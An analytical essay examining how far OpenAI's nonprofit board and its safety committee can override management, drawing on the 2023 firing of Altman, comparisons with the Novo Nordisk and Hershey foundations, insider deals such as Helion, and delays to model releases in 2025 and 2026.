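The interests of the board and management clearly diverged. Altman did not want to leave, Brockman resigned over the dismissal, and the interim chief executive tried to reverse it. The decision is also unusually easy to attribute to the board, because the directors prepared it in secret and no investor, employee group or government had asked for it. Sutskever was part of management as well as a director, but he acted against the chief executive. The decision also had serious consequences, since the company came close to losing almost all its staff.

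The decision failed the last condition because its opponents had the means to undo it and did so in four days. Some consequences lasted longer. Altman was off the board for more than three months, the outside review went ahead, and Brockman is not a director today. These were setbacks for the two men, but they were not what the board had decided on 17 November.

The reversal should lower confidence in the board more if a board with real power would have been unlikely to suffer it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a board with only nominal power has an 80% chance of being forced to take back a fired chief executive within a week, and a board with real power has a 10% chance. The likelihood ratio is then one to eight, and a reader who started at 50% should lower the probability of real control to 11%. But if clumsy handling would have raised even a powerful board's risk to 50%, the ratio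 is five to eight and the probability falls only to 38%. The example shows that the main disagreement about November 2023 is over how well a competent board would have done.

### Weak power or poor execution

Altman's own account supports the view that the board's power was nominal. On a 2024 podcast, which Musk's lawyer played to the jury, he said the board had "the legal ability to fire me" but "in practice it didn't quite work", and he called this a governance failure. Teodora Groza reaches a similar view in Verfassungsblog's *Musk v. Altman* (2026). She treats the firing as the first stress test of OpenAI's structure, blames pressure from Microsoft for the board's defeat, and sees little reason to expect the Foundation to do better.

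This reading is stronger because the board was choosing the chief executive, a decision over which a board's authority is least disputed, and it lost to people who had no votes. Altman's lawyer brought out in court that the outgoing board had technically fired him, rehired him and appointed its own successors. That is legally accurate, but the directors rehired him and chose their successors while nearly the whole staff was threatening to leave. Luciano-Adams reports that Altman's conditions for returning included the old board's removal and a new one vetted with Nadella's approval.

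Those who blame how the board carried out the dismissal can point to almost every step. The directors had no successor who supported the decision, although their announcement expressed "the utmost confidence" in Murati. They had not prepared Microsoft. Nadella testified that he "never got clarity" about the alleged lack of candour and called the firing "amateur city", according to AI News' *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* (2026). Witnesses at the trial accused the board of following bad legal advice, but experts interviewed for Atkins's *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (2026) thought poor governance was the more likely explanation.

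The directors may have had a reason for secrecy. If Sutskever was right that Altman would have quashed the discussions, they could not consult staff and investors without losing the chance to act, but without consulting them they could not know whether his removal would last. Boards can usually avoid this problem, for instance through regular evaluations of the chief executive or a succession plan. A board that can remove its chief executive only by surprise has less control than its legal rights suggest.

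That defence covers the directors' silence before Friday, but not afterwards. Once Altman knew, they had little to lose by explaining their decision to Murati and Shear, who had both asked them to, and they had a 52-page memo to draw on. They may have had legal reasons to hold back, or have wanted to protect their sources, but they gave the staff of 770 no details of the accusation and left them to choose between the board and a leader they knew.

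An explanation might not have been enough, and Murati is the best evidence of that. She had supplied most of the memo's screenshots, so she knew its contents better than almost anyone, yet she still wanted Altman to stay. Employees with less reason to distrust him would probably have been harder to persuade. Better preparation could plausibly have given the board more time and a less humiliating settlement, but it is much less clear that it would have kept Altman out. The board's power to dismiss him was therefore weaker than its legal rights, though its own mistakes make it hard to tell how much weaker.

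A separate objection is that this is weak evidence about the present board. D'Angelo is the only director left from the four who removed Altman. The people who replaced the other three have run or advised large organisations, which answers Sutskever's complaint about inexperience. The vote needed to remove Altman has also changed. In 2023 a majority required all four directors other than Altman and Brockman. Today the company's board would need five of its eight members other than Altman. If that board refused, the Foundation could replace its directors, which would take six of the eleven votes on the nonprofit board.

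The present directors may be better able to make a dismissal last, but less inclined to attempt one. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee who worked on AI safety, testified that the directors who joined after Altman's reinstatement lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law, worries about the nine people who sit on both boards. "It's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits," she said in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The events of 2023 show what these directors would face if they tried to remove Altman, but not whether they would ever want to. Two other foundations have managed something similar.

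### Two foundations whose removals held

The Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish charitable foundation, controls Novo Nordisk, which makes the obesity drug Wegovy. In 2025 the Foundation wanted to replace much of the company's board, while the board preferred to add a few new members and keep more continuity. On 21 October the chair, Helge Lund, announced that he, the vice chair and five independent directors would step down. He said they had taken into account the Foundation's "control of the majority of votes" (Novo Nordisk, 2025). On 14 November shareholders elected the Foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, to chair the company's board as well.

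Lund's statement is valuable because it came from the losing side. It records what the directors wanted, what the Foundation wanted, and why the directors gave way, so it covers both divergence and attribution. Some large minority investors withheld support. The Norwegian state's investment manager abstained and a Californian teachers' pension fund voted against, according to *Novo Nordisk Foundation Installs Lars Rebien Sørensen as Chair After Shareholder Vote*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news. They could not change the result because the Foundation held 77% of the votes, according to Asianet Newsable's *Novo Nordisk brings back former CEO to lead board*.

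The Hershey Trust, which manages its assets for a school for children in need, controls Hershey, the American chocolate maker. By late 2007 Hershey had reported four quarters of falling net income (Ivry and Fineman, 2007, *Hershey may rise on axing directors*). Its chief executive announced his retirement in October, and within days the Trust publicly criticised the company, according to Food Processing's *Eight directors booted from Hershey board*. On 11 November six independent directors resigned at the Trust's request, and two others left with them, though the Trust had not asked them to.

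The Trust acted by written consent, which lets shareholders with enough votes make decisions on paper without a meeting. In one day it changed the by-laws, enlarged the board from 11 seats to 13 and appointed eight directors (The Hershey Company, *Form 8-K*, 2007). Two days later, the New York Stock Exchange notified Hershey that its board no longer met several listing rules, and the company had fixed the problems by the end of the week. The Trust's chairman said the Trust had first spent time finding candidates who were keen to serve (The Hershey Company, 2007).

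| | OpenAI, 2023 | Novo Nordisk, 2025 | Hershey, 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of legal power | A nonprofit board with direct authority over the business | 77% of shareholder votes | More than half of shareholder votes |
| Who had to go | The chief executive | The chair, vice chair and five directors | Six directors |
| Who took over | An interim chief who wanted her predecessor back | The Foundation's chair and other nominees | Eight directors chosen in advance |
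| Source of money | Largely investors, above all Microsoft | Sales of medicines | Sales of nearly $5 billion a year |
| Workforce | 770, almost all threatening to leave | About 78,400 | More than 13,000 |
| Outcome | Reversed after four days | Took effect | Took effect |

OpenAI's board had all the formal authority it needed, so voting power does not explain the difference. Funding explains more of it. Hershey and Novo Nordisk could pay their bills from products they already sold, while OpenAI depended on outside capital to buy computing power. Sutskever said at the trial, "If there's no funding, there is no big computer." An angry investor could therefore threaten OpenAI's future without casting a vote.

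Staff mobility matters at least as much. A chocolate company keeps its factories, brands and recipes when its directors change, but much of OpenAI's value lay in the skills of its 770 employees. A competitor had offered to hire them all, so they could leave together rather than one by one. Novo Nordisk's employees had less reason to protest anyway, because the four directors they elect kept their seats.

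Neither foundation was trying to remove a chief executive whom the staff supported, which limits the comparison with OpenAI. Jacobsen (2025), in *Novo Nordisk Chair Helge Lund and six other board members*, reported that Novo Nordisk had already ousted its chief executive in May 2025 over fears that it was losing its lead in obesity drugs. The new directors were expected to support his successor's restructuring plan, according to BioSpace's *Novo Foundation replaces pharma's board, revealing deep divisions over leadership*. At Hershey, the incoming chief executive publicly welcomed the new board.

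Both foundations also acted to improve business results, so other shareholders stood to gain. The OpenAI Foundation's hardest test would be dismissing a commercially successful chief executive for the sake of the mission, and investors would lose money by accepting that decision. The Danish and American cases show that a foundation can replace a company's directors and make the change last, but they are much weaker evidence that a removal would last if investors and employees both opposed it.

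### Whether the threat still works

A threat to dismiss Altman influences him only if he thinks the board might carry it out, and the events of November 2023 made the threat less credible. A second attempt would look riskier to directors because employees learned that a collective threat to resign could reverse a board decision within days, and because three of the four directors who had voted against Altman lost their seats.

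The Foundation also has more to lose. Sutskever recalled that after the firing, executives warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman and that this would betray the mission. By his account, Toner replied that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever disagreed at the time. A board that sincerely holds Toner's view is hard to intimidate, but the view is harder to hold when the board's charity depends on company stock. The Hershey Trust also had much of its wealth in one company and acted anyway, but it expected its action to raise the value of the shares.

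On the other hand, the dismissal did harm Altman. He told the jury that he had watched years of work "about to be destroyed", and he spent months off the board while lawyers examined his conduct. He may therefore want to avoid a second fight even if he expects to win it.

As an invented example, suppose that losing his job would do Altman 100 units of harm, and that surviving another failed attempt to dismiss him would do 20. If an attempt has a 25% chance of succeeding, its expected harm to him is 40 units (0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 20). If he thinks there is a 5% chance that defying the board will provoke an attempt, the expected harm from defying it is 2 units, and he should give way on anything that matters less to him than that. Doubling the chance that an attempt succeeds raises the figure to 3, while doubling the chance that the board makes one raises it to 4. In this example, the directors'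 willingness to act matters more than their odds of winning, because even a failed attempt harms him.

The directors could raise both figures by agreeing on a successor in advance, keeping a written record of concerns, and planning what they would tell staff and investors. In March 2024 OpenAI announced an anonymous whistleblower hotline, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and new board committees. The hotline addresses what went wrong most directly, because it lets directors hear from employees without relying on the chief executive or on one colleague's screenshots. It helps only if employees trust it and directors follow up on what they hear.

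Altman could also respond to his 2023 dismissal by paying more attention to who sits on the board than to what the board wants. Sutskever's year of waiting shows that friendly directors protected Altman better than any legal rule did. "More careful" management is therefore ambiguous evidence of board control, because Altman might tell a board more either because he fears it or because he now trusts its members to agree with him. Directors could tell which by noting whether he brings them bad news early, including news that might turn them against him, but outsiders rarely see that.

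### Executives who have left since

A board can also show its power by removing someone below the chief executive. Two senior figures from November 2023, Sutskever and Murati, have since left OpenAI, but neither is known to have been removed by the board. Sutskever, who had lost his board seat in the settlement that restored Altman, resigned in 2024 and founded the startup Safe Superintelligence. In his testimony, he described leaving as his own choice, saying he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company. Murati also co-founded an AI company. These two cases don't show whether OpenAI's other senior executives left by choice.

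Even a complete list of departures would not by itself show whether the board controls the company. Boards normally choose the chief executive and let that person choose the other executives, so a powerful board might go years without removing anyone else. If Altman wanted an executive gone and the board approved, that would be weak evidence of control. It would be stronger evidence if the board removed an executive whom Altman had tried to keep.

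## Overriding a commercial decision

A commercial override happens when management wants a deal, a product or a round of financing, and the nonprofit board stops it or changes its terms. A board might be able to do this even if it can't keep a chief executive from returning after firing him. OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in November 2023 to defend their chief executive, but few of them would probably resign over a cancelled investment.

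The October 2025 restructuring made such an override harder to find, because management and the company's board now make most commercial decisions. When journalists report that "OpenAI's board" refused something, the company's board may have acted alone, which would be weaker evidence that the nonprofit is in control.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

The largest commercial plan OpenAI has reversed is its restructuring. In December 2024 it proposed to end the nonprofit's control, and on 5 May 2025 it announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. If the board had forced management to reverse the plan, that would be a major override.

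O'Brien and Beaty (2025) report in *OpenAI's CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control* that Altman and Bret Taylor, the board's chair, both said the board made the decision. Altman told employees that it followed talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Ten days later, OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, gave the same account and added that the board had acted after "serious deliberation". The Delaware Department of Justice gave the regulators more credit, saying that OpenAI changed course after "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general.

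Both versions could be true, since regulators can press a board before it votes. Both sides also had reasons to claim credit. OpenAI gains from appearing to have an independent board, and attorneys general, as elected officials, gain from a visible success.

The board's earlier position is more informative. In the same letter, OpenAI wrote that the board had spent the past year considering whether and how to reorganise, and presented the December plan as the nonprofit's own. Neither OpenAI nor Delaware described a dispute between the board and management. Both attorneys general were reviewing the plan, former employees and charities had petitioned them to block it, and a federal judge had just allowed part of Musk's lawsuit to go to trial. The two states most likely overrode both the board and management.

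Some directors may have disliked the December plan and welcomed the pressure. But management had its own reason to leave the nonprofit with some power. *OpenAI considers new powers for its nonprofit board* (Nolan, 2025) reported that in February 2025 OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defence against a hostile takeover. Because such an arrangement also protects managers from a hostile buyer, it is poor evidence that the board imposed it on them.

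The reversal has lasted, but how much it hurt the company is unclear. Altman conceded that raising money would "maybe be easier" for a "fully normal company". He thought the new structure was good enough for investors, though, and still expected a large investment from SoftBank, the Japanese technology group. OpenAI had told California that many investors had declined to invest because of the old structure, and that those who did invest had made their money conditional on changing it. The revised plan still gave investors ordinary shares and removed the profit caps, so they got much of what they wanted.

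The May 2025 decision therefore lasted, but it fails the tests of divergence and attribution. Two attorneys general were pressing for the change, so a powerless board would probably have announced the same thing. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, which means the decision is little evidence of whether the board controls the company.

### Musk's offer of $97.4 billion

Three months before that reversal, on Monday 10 February 2025, a group of investors led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. The same board unanimously refused that Friday, and Taylor said that OpenAI was "not for sale", as Fortune (2025) reported. Altman had already dismissed the bid in public, according to Semafor's *OpenAI board rejects Elon Musk's takeover bid* (2025). He was also a director, so the unanimous vote included his own. Dahl's chameleon senator could have produced the same agreement,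 so the vote doesn't show who would have prevailed if Altman and the other directors had disagreed.

The refusal was also not clearly a sacrifice. When the restructuring closed eight months later, the Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion, and the Foundation still chose the company's directors.

Musk's offer helps date the board's views on the restructuring. That Wednesday, he said he would withdraw it if Altman abandoned the conversion to a for-profit business. The directors objected that he had added new conditions and questioned whether the bid was genuine, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Rejects Elon Musk's $97.4 Billion Bid to Buy the Company*. They had good reasons not to bargain with a competitor who was suing them, but they did not use this public opportunity to say that the nonprofit should keep control.

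The vote would have been much more informative if the directors had negotiated with Musk despite Altman's objection, or used the bid to demand better terms for the nonprofit in the restructuring. A charity's board is supposed to care about the price of what it gives up. At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, two law professors disagreed about whether OpenAI's board had behaved as a charity's board should.

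### What the nonprofit gave up to investors

David Schizer, a former Columbia law dean who testified for Musk, told the jury that the nonprofit had twice given up significant value without adequately evaluating what it received in return. He was referring to Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 and the 2025 recapitalization, according to The Mendocino Voice. If he is right, the board was like Aghion and Tirole's uninformed principal, approving financing without working out what it would cost the nonprofit.

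Microsoft's planning documents give an idea of that cost. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reported that they show a target return of $92 billion on about $13 billion invested, or about seven times the money. According to California Insider, the target would also rise by 20% a year from 2025, with further adjustments for inflation, until Microsoft had received it. At 20% a year, an unpaid $92 billion grows to about $191 billion in four years. Because the nonprofit was paid last under the profit caps, a larger claim for Microsoft could leave less for the nonprofit.

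Schizer's testimony has limits. Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, asked him to assume facts that Molo still had to prove, and OpenAI's lawyers pointed out that he could not value the company's intellectual property. He could say that a board should have evaluated the deals more carefully, but not how much better it would have done by doing so. He estimated he had earned between $300,000 and $375,000 for his work on the case.

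Randall Jackson, one of OpenAI's lawyers, answered that the nonprofit's stake was worth $200 billion. He asked whether a lack of money kept OpenAI from pursuing any part of its mission. Schizer replied that OpenAI could have had more if the board had met its responsibilities. A large stake does not show that the price was fair, since a charity with $200 billion may have been entitled to $300 billion. But the stake might be worth far less if Microsoft had not paid for the computing power. OpenAI had told California's attorney general that GPT-3, its 2020 model, needed over 17,000 times the computing power of the first GPT model two years earlier, far beyond what donations could fund.

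Critics outside the courtroom also disputed what the 2025 deal should be compared with. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the blogger thezvi accepted that the deal was far better for the nonprofit than the December 2024 plan, but he compared it to talking a mugger down from taking all your money to taking half.

OpenAI's expert, New York University law professor Daniel Hemel, testified that it is "very much the norm" for large nonprofits to have for-profit affiliates, often much larger than their parents. He gave Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, as an example (AIChief's *NYU Law Prof David Hemel Takes Expert Witness Stand*). This is a good answer to anyone who finds OpenAI's structure suspicious in itself, but a weaker one to Schizer, who criticized how the board evaluated two particular deals. Unlike OpenAI's nonprofit, the Mozilla Foundation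 owns all of its company, so it does not have to bargain with outside shareholders over its portion.

The jury did not settle the matter, because it found that Musk had sued too late. It reached that finding in less than two hours, and the judge dismissed his claims, according to Compass Lexecon (2026), a consultancy that worked for OpenAI's defence.

The outside scrutiny of the 2025 recapitalization's price came from the state. Delaware's attorney general hired the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyse it and made fair financial treatment of the nonprofit one of her three aims. The nonprofit board had itself obtained an independent valuation before transferring assets to the for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Evidence that it did so again in 2023, and sent management back for better terms, would do much to answer Schizer.

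### Contracts with companies that insiders partly own

An override should be easiest to find in business deals involving the chief executive's own investments, because his interests can differ from the nonprofit's and boards routinely check such deals. The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 had worried about how little they knew of his investments. After his return, the new board created an audit committee to review conflicts, but OpenAI did not disclose the details, according to the House Oversight Committee (2026), which asked for the audit committee's records in May 2026. The Standard reported that Taylor testified that Altman had been forthright and had sent the board a note listing his conflicts before it updated its policy.

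A document that Molo showed the jury listed Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. They were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies that dealt* (2026). *OpenAI Report Card* uses the same total and describes a pattern of self-dealing. The deals differ a good deal in how much an insider stood to gain:

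| Company | Insider's interest | Dealings with OpenAI | The board's known part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helion (nuclear fusion) | Altman owns about a third, worth about $1.65 billion | Rights to buy future electricity; a proposed $500 million investment that OpenAI declined | Altman did not vote |
| Cerebras (AI chips) | Altman holds $3.2 million; Greg Brockman and Adam D'Angelo also hold shares | More than $20 billion of computing capacity | No reported change of terms |
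| Reddit (online forums) | Altman's stake was worth over $600 million in 2024; he had sold it by the end of 2025 | A $200 million data deal | Asked Altman to take part and kept approval of the final terms |
| Sierra (AI customer service) | Taylor co-founded it and runs it | A customer and partner of OpenAI | Taylor promised to stand aside |

The Cerebras contract is by far the largest. *OpenAI Report Card* puts it at $20 billion, while Reuters described a $10 billion deal in its trial coverage. The higher figure matches Cerebras' IPO prospectus, as reported in Axios' *Inside Cerebras' IPO filing* (2026). However, Altman's stake in Cerebras is less than 0.1% of his estimated $4 billion fortune, so it gave him little reason to favour the company.

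In return, OpenAI also got the right to acquire up to 10% of Cerebras, partly by buying enough computing capacity. It lent the company $1 billion as well. The right to a stake looks more like part of management's usual way of buying chips than something directors insisted on to offset the conflict of interest, because OpenAI had already negotiated a similar right to as much as 10% of AMD, another chipmaker.

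Sierra raises a different problem, because Bret Taylor, who has the conflict, chairs both boards. Taylor said in 2024 that Sierra was a customer of OpenAI and of several other suppliers, and that he would withdraw from decisions "whenever there is a potential for overlap" (Robison (2024), in *OpenAI Chair Bret Taylor says he'll recuse himself*). Reid Hoffman, an investor with stakes in other AI startups, had left the board in 2023 to avoid the appearance of such conflicts. Neither Robison nor *OpenAI Report Card* gives a value for Sierra's dealings with OpenAI, so it is hard to judge how much Taylor's promise matters.

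### The Helion investment

The Helion case comes closest to an override. Altman proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion at a valuation of roughly $35 billion, more than six times its previous one. OpenAI declined, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026), which summarised an investigation by The Wall Street Journal. Helion then cut its fundraising target from $1 billion to $250 million, at a valuation of $15 billion.

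Altman had a lot at stake. A third of Helion would have been worth nearly $12 billion at the valuation he proposed and $5 billion at the lower one, ignoring dilution from the new shares. He wanted the investment and did not get it, which satisfies the condition of divergence, at least between OpenAI and its chief executive. The refusal did OpenAI no obvious harm, since it kept its $500 million.

The report does not identify who made the formal decision, which weakens this case as evidence of board control. Altman took no part in the decision. Employees who reviewed the proposal doubted Helion's technology, and some avoided an internal discussion channel because they feared their messages would end up in court. Helion was also running low on cash and behind schedule. Finance staff or lawyers could have stopped the deal without the directors.

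Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a proposal would fail 80% of the time under a board with real control, and that staff would still stop it 50% of the time under a nominal board. The likelihood ratio is 1.6, so a reader who was 50% confident that the board had real control should move to 62% after seeing the proposal fail. Minutes showing that the audit committee rejected a proposal the finance staff had endorsed would be much stronger evidence.

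OpenAI also signed a contract giving it the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of power from Helion by 2035, and Helion has cited that contract to prospective investors. Altman testified in May 2026 that the two companies had signed an agreement in 2024 and another in March 2026, although *OpenAI Report Card* describes them as still in talks over power. He left Helion's board in March 2026. According to GeekWire, he also said that OpenAI had never bought or received any electricity from Helion.

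He also testified that his recusal covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". It did not stop him from suggesting or recommending a deal. In late 2022 he had asked the board to explore working with Helion and vouched for the idea. Wang reported that Shivon Zilis, a director at the time and the mother of some of Musk's children, testified that Altman and Brockman disclosed their interests and did not vote, but that the proposal seemed to her an outlier among OpenAI's deals. A chief executive who chooses which deals reach the board can greatly affect the outcome without voting.

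Altman not only suggested a deal with Reddit but also took part in the negotiations. He testified that they grew out of mediation under threat of legal action, and that the board asked him to take part because he knew the most about the matter. Other people were in the room. The board may have been right that his knowledge was worth the risk, but it then relied for information on someone with hundreds of millions of dollars invested in Reddit.

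Directors may also learn of a deal late. In the summer of 2025, Altman approached Stoke Space, a rocket maker in which his family's investment office held shares, about OpenAI buying it or taking a controlling stake. Wallstreetcn's *As OpenAI Plans IPO, Altman Reported to Push Company Investment* (2026), a summary of the same Journal investigation, reports that some directors did not know about the talks. Chief executives often explore ideas before taking them to a board, so this need not mean he hid anything. People close to OpenAI said the talks were no longer active after the Journal asked about them, but a board that had not heard of the talks could hardly have ended them.

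### Advertising, military work and sexual content

Critics also expected a mission-led board to resist some of OpenAI's product choices, particularly advertising, military contracts and sexual content. Management can make these choices without permission unless they raise a safety issue, so an advertising launch or a defence contract would be evidence against the nonprofit's control only if its directors had tried to stop it. If they did not object, they may have agreed or thought the decision was management's to make.

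By April 2026 OpenAI had paused work on one of these products, an "adult mode" for ChatGPT, according to Wallstreetcn, which did not report who made the decision. The timing suggests a commercial motive. In March Fidji Simo, OpenAI's most senior product executive, had told staff to treat the success of Anthropic, a rival, as a warning and to concentrate on products for professionals and businesses. OpenAI had also scaled back Sora, a video generator that Altman had championed.

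Sora is a useful comparison because OpenAI's decision to drop it can be explained without supposing that directors intervened. A company moving engineers to business software has reason to drop a consumer product even when its chief executive likes it, and the same reason would explain the pause in adult mode. The nonprofit board could have directly stopped adult mode only if its safety committee had treated it as a safety risk, for instance to children.

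## Delaying a release: the record from 2022 to mid-2026

The nonprofit board can halt a model's release on safety grounds, so release dates are a good place to look for evidence of its control. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. OpenAI has not published the names of the models, the length of the delays or their cost.

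### How OpenAI decides to release a model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the company's rules for its most dangerous models. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research, with two thresholds in each area. A model at the "High" threshold significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Such a model needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" threshold creates a new kind of threat and needs safeguards even during development. This rule was behind OpenAI's decision in August 2026 to slow work on a model called Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

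Four steps lead to a release:

1. OpenAI's staff measure what the model can do and how well its safeguards work.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different departments, recommends which safeguards the model needs.
3. The chief executive, or someone he designates, accepts or rejects that advice and decides whether the model is safe enough to release, as Stokel-Walker explains.
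4. Company leaders brief the safety committee on the test results for major releases. The committee can ask for more data, require more safeguards or halt the release.

Management controls the first three steps. In the framework's first version, the chief executive, Sam Altman, also appointed the Safety Advisory Group's members, according to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*. Altman can overrule the group, so it would be a very clear sign of real control if the safety committee restored a safeguard that the group had recommended and he had rejected.

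The public would notice a refusal by the committee only if OpenAI had already announced a date or someone disclosed the refusal later. Altman could postpone a model himself because he expected the committee to object. The committee could ask for one more test, and the launch could slip without anyone calling it a refusal. Management could also treat a model as a minor update and not brief the committee.

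The framework doesn't cover everything the committee oversees. Kolter told O'Brien (2025) that the committee deals with "the entire swath of safety and security issues", including chatbots' effects on mental health. The framework has no threshold for those effects, so the committee needs some other way to hear about them.

OpenAI last updated the framework in April 2025, before the restructuring, and Not For Private Gain points out that it omits the committee's power to halt a release. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet Californian and European law, but said the older document remained the foundation of its approach. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the newer framework, but Not For Private Gain says this version drops the responsibilities assigned to the Safety Advisory Group. A release that bypassed the group might therefore break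 OpenAI's policy without exposing the company to those penalties.

### Launches the board heard about late

According to Helen Toner, OpenAI's directors learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from social media, so they had no chance to delay it.

GPT-4 raised the same problem. At the time, OpenAI and Microsoft sent new models to a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was separate from the nonprofit board. Rosie Campbell, the former safety employee who testified at the Musk trial, said Microsoft had offered GPT-4 to users in India through Bing before the joint board had evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She didn't think the model posed a huge risk, but she wanted OpenAI "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful".

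Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter and Altman's biographer, wrote in 2025 that the directors learned of the Indian test when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting. Neither Altman nor Greg Brockman had mentioned the test at the meeting. Hagey also wrote that Altman had told the board the joint body had approved three changes to GPT-4, but when Toner asked for the paperwork, she found approval for only one.

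A similar dispute arose over GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced eleven days before the board dismissed Altman. According to Hagey, Altman told Mira Murati that the legal department thought this model could skip the joint review, but the company's top lawyer then told her he had not said that. Altman has denied trying to deceive the board.

These episodes are fairly strong evidence that the board was poorly informed, although skipping a review may have mattered less for safety than it sounds. Lopatto, who covered the trial for The Verge, noted Toner's remark that the joint body's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, so the early reviews may not have caught much. Microsoft and OpenAI's management decided when people could use GPT-4. The directors never tried to delay it, so nobody learned whether they could have.

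OpenAI's management kept to its planned launch date for GPT-4o, 13 May 2024, and any compromise was in the quality of the safety tests. The Washington Post reported that July that the company had squeezed the tests into a single week to meet the date, and had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. Under the first version of the framework, the board was the highest authority for judging new models, so it could have asked for more time. There is no public sign that it objected, or that anyone told it about the schedule.

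### The safety committee with and without Altman

OpenAI formed the safety committee on 28 May 2024, fifteen days after it launched GPT-4o. Roth's *OpenAI has a new safety team* reports that Altman led it with two other directors, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. The members also included several of OpenAI's technical managers, among them the chief scientist and the head of security. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Altman was therefore helping to oversee releases he was also responsible for approving.

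The committee spent its first 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safety processes and then recommended that the committee itself become more independent. In September 2024 Kolter became chair, with D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone as the other members. Altman left, and OpenAI declined to comment on his departure. These changes made the committee more independent, but they're weak evidence that the board overrode Altman, because nobody has shown that he wanted to stay.

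The Verge reported that the new committee could, "along with the full board", delay a release until the company addressed safety concerns, and that all four of its members sat on OpenAI's main board. That wording did not make clear whether the four could stop a launch if the other directors disagreed. The memorandum settled this a year later by giving the power to the committee itself. Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements with the two states largely confirmed the authority his committee already had.

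In *OpenAI*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode about the restructuring, Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer with Not For Private Gain, argued that the committee had real power to halt releases but that its members might not be willing to use it.

### Two delays that the public could see

In July 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI was postponing an open-weight model it had planned to release the following week. He said the team needed more time to run safety tests and review high-risk areas. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer can't withdraw it if a problem emerges. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes Aidan Clark, a research leader at OpenAI: "This one can't be deprecated." OpenAI released the model on 5 August, about three weeks late.

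According to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo*, this was the model's second postponement that summer, while OpenAI was competing with Google, Anthropic and xAI. OpenAI lost time against those rivals but probably little revenue, since it was giving the model away.

Neither Altman nor Clark credited the safety committee with the delay. The reasons they gave would have persuaded a cautious manager even without a board, so the delay is about as likely whether or not the board controls the company (a likelihood ratio close to 1). The committee may still have asked for the delay, which could be one of the two Kolter later mentioned.

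The American government caused a much clearer delay in June 2026. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Altman told staff that officials would approve access "customer by customer", according to Reuters reporter Babu, citing The Information.

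OpenAI confirmed the limits on Friday 26 June, as The Journal's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reported. The White House lifted its objection after technical tests and talks with executives. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) gave the new general release date as Thursday 9 July, 13 days after OpenAI confirmed the limits.

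OpenAI complained that the arrangement "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders" and others, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. It complied because it thought cooperating was the best way to get a wider release within weeks. Most customers had to wait for the new model, but the delay may have hurt OpenAI's competitive position less than usual because its main rival, Anthropic, was also under restrictions. In early June, export controls had forced Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two of its top models, according to Fortune (2026).

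The GPT-5.6 delay meets all four conditions for evidence of control, but it shows control by the government. OpenAI said publicly that it disagreed, reporters identified the officials who had asked, customers went without the product, and the limits stayed in place until the White House lifted them. If the safety committee also wanted a slower launch, the government's request would have made its own unnecessary, and outsiders would never have known the committee's view.

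### Kolter's answer under oath

O'Brien asked Kolter in November 2025 whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one. Kolter said the committee could request delays until the company met certain conditions, but he declined to say whether it had done so, because its proceedings were confidential.

He answered six months later, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. According to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, he testified on 12 May 2026 that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". Lopatto and Field's live coverage also records the two requests. He added that "many other times" the committee's questions or requests for data before its final review had ended up delaying a model. He said there had been no pushback.

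| | Open-weight model, 2025 | GPT-5.6, 2026 | The committee's two formal requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked for the delay | Unknown; Altman announced it | Two White House offices | The safety committee |
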